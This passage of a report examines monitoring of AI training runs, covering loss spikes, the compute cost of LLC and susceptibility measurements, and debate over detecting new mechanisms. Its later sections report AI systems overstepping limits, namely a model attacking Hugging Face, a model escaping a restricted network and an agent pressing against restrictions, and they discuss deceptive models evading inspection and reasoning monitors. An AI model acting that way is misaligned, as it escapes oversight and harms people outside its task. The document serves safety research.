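On the same batches, the 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final run as the 32B model. The batches alone therefore don't determine the spikes, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because the models' learning rates and architectures differed.

In the 375B run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. After restarts from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The team deliberately lets its program keep restarting from one checkpoint, so that an engineer can tell from repeated failures that the checkpoint itself is bad.

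Spikes also continued late into the 375B model's training. About half of those in phase 1 came in the first 40 percent of the phase, whereas the vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40 percent of its run. The K2 Team suspects this is because K2-Horizon's larger models kept their peak learning rate throughout pretraining. People monitoring a run therefore can't assume that spikes will become rare later on.

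The gradient norm helped predict loss spikes only shortly before they happened. In the 375B run, each standard deviation increase in the norm over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but the norm 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable predictive value. The OLMo 2 report says that large jumps in the gradient norm often preceded loss spikes, which is consistent with this short warning time.

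DeepSeek found that rollbacks didn't stop spikes from recurring in its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the layers that contain these subnetworks, and the routing seemed to make the values more extreme. DeepSeek's first remedy chooses the routes with a slightly older copy of the parameters, which breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. This adds about 20 percent to the training time while active, so the software turns it on after a spike and later turns it off. The second remedy limits certain values inside the subnetworks to between −10 and 10. DeepSeek says that both remedies work but that it doesn't fully understand why.

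The open lab Marin had to change the architecture of its 32-billion-parameter model halfway through training to stop loss spikes. It had tightened the limit on the gradient norm, limited unusually large updates and then skipped them, but by step 80,000 these measures could no longer prevent the spikes. Rebuilding the optimizer's running averages helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer also failed. Marin then changed the model to normalize its queries and keys, keeping the existing weights. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared.

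A monitor for new mechanisms would probably have raised many alarms during those 300 steps. Some would have been correct in a sense, since the attention heads had to relearn their functions, but the developer would already have known about most of the recovered abilities.

### Planned changes that move the curves

Developers also change the training on purpose. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the random movement of the weights and lowers the loss on many kinds of text. In the first stage after pretraining, the average loss of K2-Horizon's largest model fell from 0.81 to 0.65 while the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its peak.

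A new data mixture can have a larger effect. The same model's average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 between the two phases of pretraining. The K2 Team had changed the data, discarded the optimizer's running averages and restarted the learning rate from near zero, so we can't tell from the loss how much each change contributed. A loss of 1.10 is well above the monitor's lower threshold of 0.97, which illustrates why the team says fixed thresholds need retuning when the normal range shifts.

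Longer contexts cause another kind of shift. DeepSeek-V4 started training with sequences of about 4,000 tokens and ended with about a million. In longer sequences, the average token has more text before it, which can make it easier to predict even if the model has learned nothing new. Probe texts of fixed length avoid this effect, but they don't remove the effects of changes to the model itself, such as DeepSeek-V4's switch to sparse attention during training, after which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier text.

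When training rolls back to a checkpoint, the monitor also has to return to its state at that checkpoint and drop the data from the discarded branch. The 375B run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times. A monitor that treated each repeat as new evidence could count the same small change repeatedly until it triggered an alarm. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compared digital fingerprints of the repeated steps with the originals to check that each restart was valid. It used the training loss only to judge stability, and used held-out text to draw conclusions about learning.

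The training data can also change by accident. Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss shifted and did not return to its earlier level, while the validation loss stayed steady. The developers concluded that a poor shuffling method had grouped similar texts together, and the shift disappeared when they replaced the method.

The run's log should therefore record every restart and every change in learning rate, data, context length, batch size and software. Ignoring alarms for some time after each change would be the simplest way to use the log, but it could miss real problems because new data is also a likely source of new abilities and memorized text. During the same stage of Marin's training, the data accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, in a different format from the usual test. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison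 model on the usual version, because it assigned very low probability to that version's calculation marks. A probe set in the usual format would probably have shown a lasting rise in loss on those marks, which a monitor that ignored alarms after the planned change might have missed.

It would be better to keep the alarms on during a planned change and subtract the shift in loss that the whole probe set shares. If a lower learning rate reduces the average loss by 0.05 nats but one group of tokens improves by 1 nat, that group's improvement still needs an explanation. A developer could also train a short branch from the same checkpoint without the planned change and compare the two runs. Comparing two models that receive the same batches can help too, because an event at the same step in both is more likely to come from the data.

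### Has a spike ever marked a new ability?

None of the developers of these runs tied a loss spike to a new capability or behaviour. The documented effects on ability are declines, such as when wide spikes pushed Ling's test scores towards random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and text, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found almost the same validation loss. This is some evidence that the spikes did no harm, but validation loss is an average, so it could stay the same while the model got better at predicting some tokens and worse at others.

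The closest link between loss spikes and unexpected mechanisms comes from grokking, where some runs show repeated, recoverable spikes called Slingshots. Chen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace Slingshots to numerical errors in the loss calculation. Only one of the studies also covered language models, which showed abnormal logit growth but no Slingshots.

New behaviours can appear without a spike. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw no significant spikes in the loss or gradient norm of the training run in which they planted backdoors and ran other experiments. A detector for upward jumps would also miss the induction bump, in which the loss falls.

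Whether loss spikes change what a model can do is still poorly tested, partly because developers rarely keep the necessary checkpoints. Half of the spikes in phase 1 of the 375B run's final history lasted four steps or fewer. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps, and ordinary learning between those could easily hide the effect of a short spike. To test for such effects, a developer would have to keep the checkpoints on both sides of each spike, including those on branches it later discards.

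## What monitoring would cost at frontier scale

Some of the measurements described so far would add almost nothing to the cost of training a large model, while others could cost more than the training itself. The budget below is an illustration based on assumed settings and prices, which are then compared with published experiments.

Suppose a model has N active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Reading a token takes about 2N operations. Training on it takes about 6N, because the software also has to compute the slope of the loss. Training therefore takes:

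6N × 15 trillion = 90 trillion × N operations

If N is 100 billion, and a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour, training takes 6.25 million GPU-hours and costs $12.5 million.

### Recording losses

Scoring a probe set of a million tokens takes 2N × 1 million operations, so scoring it at 1,000 checkpoints takes 2 billion × N. That is about 0.002 percent of training, or $280 in the example. Storing the loss for each token at every checkpoint takes 2 GB at two bytes per loss. Float16, a common two-byte format, stores losses between 2 and 4 nats in steps of about 0.002, which is precise enough for single tokens.

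How the developer picks the tokens affects the compute needed more than the number of checkpoints does. A million tokens in passages of 1,000 tokens come from only 1,000 documents. If the developer spread them across 100,000 passages of that length, as Chang and colleagues spread tokens across theirs, the model would have to read 100 million tokens, and monitoring would take 0.2 percent of the training compute. That is still practical for measuring losses, but not for a method that scores the probe set thousands of times at each checkpoint.

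Logging the loss on every training token takes hardly any extra computation, but the log would take up 30 TB, written at about 3.5 MB per second over a 100-day run. The log wouldn't have to include the text if the developer could reconstruct the order of the data, as researchers can for Pythia.

### A budget for susceptibilities

Susceptibilities cost far more than losses because a sampler has to try many slightly altered versions of each component. Suppose the developer measures 100 components at 100 checkpoints, with 800 draws each. At every draw, the software computes a gradient on 16,384 tokens and scores the million-token probe set. As a share of training, this costs:

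components × checkpoints × draws × (gradient tokens + probe tokens / 3) / training tokens

Scoring a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so each probe token counts as a third of a training token, whatever the model's size N. The result is about 19 percent of the cost of training, or $2.3 million in the example, which is more than 8,000 times the cost of recording losses. The estimator also needs one set of draws in which all the weights vary, which would add about 1 percent to this cost.

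Scoring the probe set accounts for 95 percent of the work, so a smaller gradient batch saves very little:

| Change | Cost as a share of training | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | |
| 10 components instead of 100 | 1.9% | Mechanisms in the other 90 |
| 100 draws instead of 800 | 2.3% | Precision |
| 100,000 probe tokens instead of a million | 2.7% | Rare patterns |
| 29 checkpoints instead of 100 | 5.4% | Timing |
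| 4,096 gradient tokens instead of 16,384 | 18% | Some stability in the sampler |

Cutting the number of draws to 100 would make the noise about 2.8 times as large if the draws were independent. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so the precision is lower with either number of draws than it would be if they were independent. With a tenth of the probe tokens, a pattern that affects one token in 10,000 would appear about ten times instead of 100, which is too few to form a recognizable cluster.

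Measuring fewer components is the riskiest choice if the developer doesn't know what to look for. Even 100 components may be a small share of the total. A model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads has 5,120 heads, and measuring all of them would take 9.5 times as much compute as training. The developer could treat each layer as one component, but would then know only roughly where a change occurred. Baker and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that a small subset of heads may be enough, but a developer would still have to choose the subset before knowing where a new mechanism will form.

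When the sampler changes only one head, the layers below it produce the same output at every draw. The software could store that output and recompute only the layers above, without losing any information. This would roughly halve the scoring work for heads spread evenly through the model. For a million tokens and 10,000 numbers per token, the stored output would take 20 GB.

Using fewer components, draws and probe tokens together, as in the table, would reduce the compute needed for monitoring to 0.03 percent of that used for training. It is unclear how much could be detected from such a sparse and noisy record.

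### The budget against published experiments

For the per-token results on their 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws each, with gradient batches of 16,384 tokens. They scored about 164,000 tokens from each of at least 13 collections of text, over two million in all. With 400 draws and that larger probe set, measuring 100 components at 100 checkpoints of the frontier model would again take about 19 percent as much compute as training. With the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues used, and the original 800 draws, it would take about 15 percent as much, provided the tokens came from whole passages.

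The operation count can greatly underestimate the computing time needed. Baker and colleagues ran 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours each to analyse one checkpoint of each of their four small models, or about 200 GPU-hours per model. At 100 trillion operations per second, the counted operations would have taken well under an hour. The gap should be narrower for a frontier model, because small models run inefficiently on large chips, but the 19 percent is better read as a minimum.

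Baker and colleagues measured all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models at a single checkpoint, which cost around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. At $2 per GPU-hour and 100 trillion operations per second, training Pythia-1.4B would cost about $14,000, so measuring one checkpoint cost more than a third as much as the whole training run. The team covered 29 checkpoints in a less detailed analysis of a 3-million-parameter model. Measuring every head of Pythia-1.4B at that many checkpoints would cost $145,000, about ten times as much as training, whereas Baker and colleagues say the total is typically comparable to the cost of training.

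The share is smaller for the imagined frontier model mainly because it trains on 50 times as many tokens as Pythia, while the number of draws stays the same. Timaeus reports that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often give consistent measurements even for large models, which offers some support for keeping the number fixed. But consistent measurements can all be wrong in the same way, and Ji and colleagues found that the sampler strays too far from the checkpoint. Reliable estimates might therefore need different settings, and perhaps many more draws.

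### The largest models reached

A single LLC estimate for the whole model takes much less compute than a set of susceptibilities, because it doesn't require a separate run for each component or repeated scoring of a probe set. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest, they used four chains of 100 steps with 65,536 tokens per step, and each estimate took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU. Using the same settings at 100 checkpoints of the frontier model would take about 0.017 percent of the training compute, or $2,200.

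Urdshals and colleagues checked their LLC estimates against how far they could compress each model. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher LLC should need finer rounding, and over selected ranges of checkpoints the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, so some of the agreement may come from that shared trend rather than from the LLC tracking smaller differences between checkpoints.

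The estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues consider these values unrealistic. The estimates also depended on the sampler's settings. The researchers therefore kept the settings fixed for each model and compared only checkpoints of the same model, assuming the error would stay similar throughout training.

The shape of the LLC curve is a more immediate problem for monitoring. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly during training, with no obvious stage boundaries to act on. The checkpoints ran from step 2,000 to step 90,000, so they don't cover the formation of the induction circuit. A whole-model measure that takes little compute may fail to reveal a new mechanism, just as the average loss does.

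In its outlook for 2025, Timaeus planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions. In 2026, Ji and colleagues still gave 6.9 billion as the largest size for Pythia and 9 billion for related work on a reward model. Baker and colleagues saw no theoretical or practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion, but were less sure that their simple data analysis would find interesting structure in larger models.

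### Testing samplers on known answers

Nobody knows a language model's true LLC, so it is hard to tell whether a sampler works on one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians can calculate the true LLC. These networks only multiply their input by a chain of matrices. With just two weights, a and b, the output is a × b × input. If the correct output equals the input, any pair with ab = 1, such as 2 and 0.5, fits perfectly. The data constrain only one direction out of two, so the LLC is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be if they constrained both.

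Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler could give accurate average estimates at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Two adaptive versions, which adjust the step size for each weight using its recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by LLC. Ranking may matter more than accuracy for monitoring, which mainly has to detect whether the LLC has risen.

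One of the adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD, also made bad settings easier to recognize. When its step size was too large, it returned absurdly high estimates or no number. On a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD for their work on induction, while the experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and the reward model used adaptive versions.

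The samplers' errors also depended on how tightly the data constrained the network. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low where the constraints were loosest and accurate elsewhere. The adaptive versions' estimates were too high at the more typical solutions. This is a problem for monitoring because the constraints change during training, so a rise in the estimate could come partly from a change in the sampler's error.

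Theory doesn't yet establish how many draws would be enough. In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) derived how much computation sampling takes when the loss is shaped like a single bowl. With a large dataset and small batches, halving the error takes about four times as much computation. To leading order, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about the same computation with any batch of up to 100 examples, and twice as much with 200. But these results assume that the slope of the loss grows at most in proportion to distance. In a three-layer linear network, it can grow as the fifth power of distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that current guarantees exclude such cases. Their benchmark is therefore better evidence than these guarantees that samplers can work, but it covers networks without attention and far below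 frontier size.

### Storing and loading checkpoints

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB at two bytes each, so saving only the weights at 1,000 checkpoints would take 2,000 TB. To restart training from a checkpoint, developers also need the optimizer's running averages and usually a more precise copy of the weights. With Adam, these typically add 12 TB per checkpoint. Measuring loss requires only the weights, and developers can delete each checkpoint after measuring it, but they then couldn't test it on new probe texts after an alarm.

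K2-Horizon shows what one team kept when pretraining a 375-billion-parameter model. A checkpoint was saved every 250 steps and one in 20 was kept, so the 450,000 steps produced about 1,800 checkpoints, of which about 90 were kept. At two bytes per weight, those 90 would take up about 68 TB, and all 1,800 would take up about 1,350 TB. Keeping all of them would have let researchers date a change 20 times more precisely.

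Loading a checkpoint is also slow, because a large model's weights are split over many GPUs. Holding 2 TB of weights takes at least 15 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. A separate analysis cluster may have to split the weights differently from the training cluster, and reading them at 10 GB per second would take over three minutes. The developer can measure losses without loading a checkpoint by briefly pausing the run and scoring the probe set on the GPUs that already hold the model. With 15 million tokens per training step, scoring a million tokens would take about 2 percent as long as one step.

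Sampling takes more memory than training, according to Timaeus, though standard methods of splitting a model over several GPUs keep the memory use manageable. If all the weights vary, the sampler has to store their gradients, a fixed copy of the checkpoint to pull them back towards and, in adaptive versions, a running average. If only one component varies, it stores these extra numbers only for that component.

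### Delay and tuning

Susceptibilities could arrive too late to be useful. Suppose training takes 100 days, with one checkpoint a day to analyze, and each analysis takes as much computation as the training cluster does in 4.5 hours. A separate cluster a fifth as large would need about 22 hours per checkpoint and could just keep up. A cluster a twentieth as large would need almost four days per checkpoint, so it would have analyzed only about 27 of the 100 by the time training ended.

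A one-day delay is 1 percent of this run. That might be acceptable for a mechanism that takes weeks to form, but the induction circuit in large models formed 1 or 2 percent of the way into training. Fine-tuning can finish in a few dozen steps, so the developer would have to pause it at each checkpoint and wait for the result.

Someone has to tune the sampler before taking these measurements. Urdshals and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.001 for their smallest model to 0.000003 for their largest, and Wang and colleagues used 0.0000001 for the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Trying three values each for the step size, the pull towards the checkpoint and the weight on the loss gives 27 combinations. With the budget's 800 draws and 16,384 tokens per draw, testing them all for one component at one checkpoint would take 0.002 percent of training compute. Repeating this for every component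 and checkpoint would take 24 percent, more than the measurements themselves. Choosing among the 27 results is a harder problem than the compute, because there is no known answer to check them against.

Curvature measurements like those of Ji and colleagues might avoid much of this computation. A single backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so the compute needed to estimate the total curvature needn't grow with the number of components. One such pass over a million tokens at each of 1,000 checkpoints would take about 0.007 percent of the compute used for training. However, these measurements wouldn't show which texts a component responds to.

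### Security and staff

Every checkpoint on an analysis cluster is another copy that someone could steal, and a late checkpoint may be almost as valuable as the finished model. Compression makes theft easier, because a trillion weights at four bits each fill only 500 GB. Timaeus has worked with the UK AI Security Institute on what the limits of compression imply for weight theft. A developer could reduce the risk by measuring the model where it trains and sending out only the results. The 2 GB of probe losses contain far less information than the weights, although losses on private training texts would still need protection.

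Staff costs depend mostly on false alarms. Testing the 510 clusters from the Pythia study at 1,000 checkpoints means 510,000 tests. If one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, and each alarm takes half a day to investigate, the work would take 255 working days, or about a year for one person. A stricter test that gives one false alarm in 100,000 would produce only about five, but it would also raise real alarms later. Staff would also have to be available throughout the run.

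### Compared with testing behaviour

Behavioural tests vary in cost as much as internal measurements do. Suppose a set of 10,000 questions takes 2,000 tokens per question, including the answer, and a set of 1,000 agent tasks takes a million tokens per task. If the software processes each token once, the costs in the example are:

| Measurement | Checkpoints | Share of training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
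| Losses on the probe set | 1,000 | 0.002% | $280 |
| LLC of the whole model | 100 | 0.017% | $2,200 |
| 10,000 questions | 1,000 | 0.04% | $5,600 |
| 1,000 agent tasks, one attempt each | 100 | 0.2% | $28,000 |
| 1,000 agent tasks, 32 attempts each | 100 | 7% | $890,000 |
| Susceptibilities of 100 components | 100 | 19% | $2.3 million |

The cost figures for the tests are probably too low, because a model writes its answers one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently than scoring a fixed text. Agents also need computers to work on, and some answers need expert graders. Even so, one attempt at each agent task would cost about a hundredth as much as measuring the susceptibilities, and it would directly show whether the model can do the task. Repeated attempts would reduce the cost difference, but they may be necessary for rare behaviours such as the agent backdoor that researchers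 looked for with 32 attempts per prompt.

A developer could record losses, which take less compute to measure than susceptibilities, at all 1,000 checkpoints and use them to choose five checkpoints at which to compute susceptibilities. This would take about 0.9 percent as much compute as training. But it would miss mechanisms that don't show up in the losses, and detecting those is the main reason for measuring susceptibilities.

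Outsiders can't replace most of these assumptions with real figures. Frontier laboratories generally don't publish how many checkpoints they keep, whether they record losses on individual tokens, or how much they spend on testing during a run. Some may have tried LLC or susceptibility estimates on much larger models than those in the published work. For outsiders, the biggest unknown in the budget is how many components and draws a frontier model would need, because the total cost is proportional to both.

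## Why researchers disagree about its priority

Researchers who agree on what every measurement shows can still disagree about whether safety researchers should spend their time monitoring training. Supporters argue that it could reveal behaviours that tests miss, while there is still time to correct them. Critics doubt that the important changes are distinct enough to detect, or think that simpler methods would do more good.

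### Tests cover what their authors thought of

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's tests had not covered this behaviour. OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

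Timaeus hopes to make tests more informative by looking at how a model gets its score. In "singular psychometrics", a project with the UK AI Security Institute, it asked whether singular learning theory can be used to distinguish a model that memorized the answers from one that learned a general method. Two such models could get the same score but behave very differently on new questions.

However, OpenAI found its model's failures without any such tool. It monitored limited use, paused access, and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reports that improving the model on those tests made it safer in real use. But with this approach, nobody can respond until the behaviour has happened. That may be acceptable for an unauthorized upload, but not for an action that does serious harm the first time. Early warning would be most valuable for such actions, but they also provide the fewest past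 examples for calibrating an alarm.

### Correcting a behaviour while it forms

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues compare current practice to film-makers who leave problems to be fixed in editing, and they give evidence that late repairs are often shallow. Safety fine-tuning can fail when someone fine-tunes the model again on harmless data, puts a forbidden question in the past tense, or asks it in a language with little training text. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. Changing the prompts left the bias in the model.

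These examples show that late repairs can be weak, but they don't show that early repairs are stronger. To compare them, researchers could remove a behaviour from one copy of a model halfway through training and from another copy at the end, then see how easily it returns in each. Developers can also prevent some problems without watching for early signs. For example, closing loopholes in the reward reduces the misalignment that tends to accompany reward hacking.

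Another reason to look early is that a finished model might hide what it can do. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later advised Timaeus, argued in 2022 that a deceptive model might work against the tools used to inspect it. It could therefore be easier to understand training well enough to catch deception before it develops than to detect it in the finished model. Developers already worry about a milder version of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested.

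But deception might develop without much warning. A model could learn to plan and to understand its own situation for ordinary reasons, then start using both skills against its developers after a small further change that might hardly affect its loss on ordinary text.

A model measured on fixed text doesn't choose what to write, so it has fewer opportunities to mislead, though it could still change its predictions if it recognized the text. Developers could also weaken the signal by training against it. OpenAI advises hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning. Similarly, if a developer keeps adjusting the training data until an alarm based on susceptibilities stops, the remaining problems may be ones that susceptibilities can't detect.

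### Distinct steps or constant change

When Timaeus launched in 2023, it said the strongest critique it knew of its approach was that, although phase transitions do occur in neural network training, it was unclear how common they are or whether they are a good target for alignment research.

The term "phase transition" has two meanings here. Many people use it for any S-shaped loss curve. In singular learning theory, it can also mean that an ideal statistical learner switches from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. To leading order, such a learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of:

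n × loss + LLC × ln n

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but an LLC 10 higher. With n = 1,000 examples, the lower loss gives the complex solution an advantage of 10, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 69, so the learner selects the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 92, so the learner selects the complex one. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples.

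A real network learns by gradient descent and doesn't make this calculation, so an S-shaped curve doesn't prove that a transition of the second kind caused it. A Timaeus researcher acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet established such transitions in realistic networks. An alarm needs only a visible change in some curve, but the theory's explanation of that change requires a transition of the second kind.

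Another critic objected that a detector would go off constantly, so detecting and locating transitions would be of little use unless researchers could also understand them. The researcher replied that large transitions should be easier to find and that most small ones would be too hard to see to cause many alarms. But he recognized that this could also make the programme fail, because there might be a few large transitions that anyone can see without new tools, while everything relevant to safety happens in transitions too small to detect without a great deal of computation or much better methods.

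The evidence since then is mixed. Timaeus and its collaborators found stages in the training of small transformers that did not show in the loss curve. But in the larger Pythia models that researchers have tested, the LLC rose smoothly, and even a model with 14 million parameters had hundreds of distinct clusters of susceptibilities. This suggests that small changes may be the norm in larger models, and that the difficulty will be choosing which ones to investigate. Researchers have mostly tested these tools on harmless skills, so it is unclear whether the tools would reveal dangerous behaviours.

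### What singular learning theory explains

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well. The theory describes which solutions an ideal learner will favour as data accumulates, but those solutions give the right answers on new cases only if the network's built-in biases suit the real world. The same mathematics could describe a learner whose biases suit it badly.

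Developers want to know what a new mechanism will do on inputs that nobody has tested, but a monitoring alarm could show that a structure had formed without giving any reason to expect one behaviour rather than another.

Some evidence suggests the theory can help predict which solution a model will learn. Timaeus describes transformers that learned to fit regression problems from examples in their context, either by using a general method or by memorizing the particular tasks in their training data. Models memorized the tasks when there were few and used the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorization. The LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks, which fits the theory's trade-off between loss and complexity. However, the researchers already knew both solutions, so this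 falls far short of predicting an unknown behaviour.

An alarm that had been checked on many training runs could still work even if the theory behind it were wrong. But without a reliable theory, developers would have little reason to trust it on a much larger model until they had checked it there too.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

Some researchers who once aimed to understand networks in detail make a different criticism. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a safety goal.

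The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and probing (training a simple classifier on the model's activations), and designing a new method only after these have failed. As an example, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, in which adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as simple and boring but effective.

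Susceptibilities don't yet do well by this standard. They need far more computation than a probe, and researchers have rarely compared the two on the same task. Their best practical result is the repaired reward model, but SteerRM achieved gains of similar size without retraining.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic position is "quietly broken". It describes the older programme as a bet that real understanding will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. Its objection to the pragmatic position applies naturally to unanticipated mechanisms, since choosing a task for one seems to require anticipating it. Biderman and colleagues would also want more than a successful classifier, because they argue that a prediction without an explanation is not yet scientific understanding. They also argue that companies' needs have pushed interpretability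 towards explaining the outputs of finished models instead of how behaviours develop.

But research on unanticipated behaviours can meet the pragmatic standard. In a blind test, for example, researchers could search for implanted backdoors without knowing what they were, and the result would be measurable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also allows curiosity-driven research, if researchers limit the time they spend on it and check the result on a proxy task. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon researchers should have to show that the work is useful than about whether anyone should study training.

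### Measurements that speed up training

Developmental measurements can also help developers build capable models faster. In one case, choosing data by learning time made the loss fall 11 percent faster. Timaeus acknowledged at its launch that its research might accelerate AI capabilities, and said it would decide for each project whether to publish.

If a monitoring method also makes training cheaper, companies have a reason to develop it themselves, so safety researchers might contribute more by working on something else. But a company interested in efficiency would probably focus on the tokens that make up most of the loss. Rare behaviours contribute very little to the loss, so companies might leave the work of detecting them undone.

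### What laboratories already check during training

Developers mostly look for dangerous abilities by testing the model's behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models similarly asks signatories to run lighter tests at set points in development, defined for example by time or training compute.

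Formal rules may still leave gaps during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with European and Californian law in mind, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so a model that is still training may fall outside the framework.

OpenAI added much more monitoring in 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers examine the model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

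OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. The susceptibility budget is measured against total training compute instead, but the estimate still shows that a developer will spend substantial compute on monitoring it considers useful. The activation classifiers have much narrower aims than a search for unknown mechanisms, because they look for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. They can also help stop an action in progress, whereas a developmental signal would at best show that such actions were becoming more likely.

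In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described this as a goal it had not yet reached. Its guidelines include reviewing the training data and using checkpoints from frontier runs to test whether a model can escape its restricted environment. The Indian Express reports that they also call for a live monitor that can automatically pause a run. Thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also includes analysis of previous runs. Neither summary mentions token losses or susceptibilities.

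OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a loss-based measure, along with other evaluations to set agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also be poor at detecting new mechanisms, because it depends only on the average loss. In the earlier example, a skill that affects one token in a thousand lowers perplexity only from 12.18 to 12.15.

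Safety cases could create more demand for evidence from training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. The first is that training did not reward subversion. Tests of the finished model alone can't establish this, so evaluators would need records of what the model did during training and how it was scored. Developmental signals might add evidence about when the model's behaviour changed.

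Using training alarms too early as evidence that a model is safe carries a risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and companies could continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. An alarm that nobody has tested on known dangerous behaviours would make this worse, because people could mistake the lack of a warning for evidence of safety.

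### The unauthorized actions of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked the Hugging Face platform while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

In September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September. NDTV also reports that training resumed on 1 October, which fits an 11-day stop only if the incident happened on 20 September. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity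 by its agents.

An agent can escape its environment only if the containment has a gap and the agent has both the skill to find it and a tendency to try. Measuring the model would not have revealed the misconfigured network. A forecast of the model's skill might have helped, but OpenAI already had evidence in August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Developmental signals could have helped most with the tendency to try, because OpenAI's existing tests had missed it in the long-running model.

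Before OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its tests had shown more deception than in the previous model and more actions beyond what the user had authorized. Ordinary pretraining losses would probably have revealed little about either tendency. Yet OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, according to thezvi, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This suggests that OpenAI thought later training could correct the problem, though it doesn't prove that pretraining played no part.

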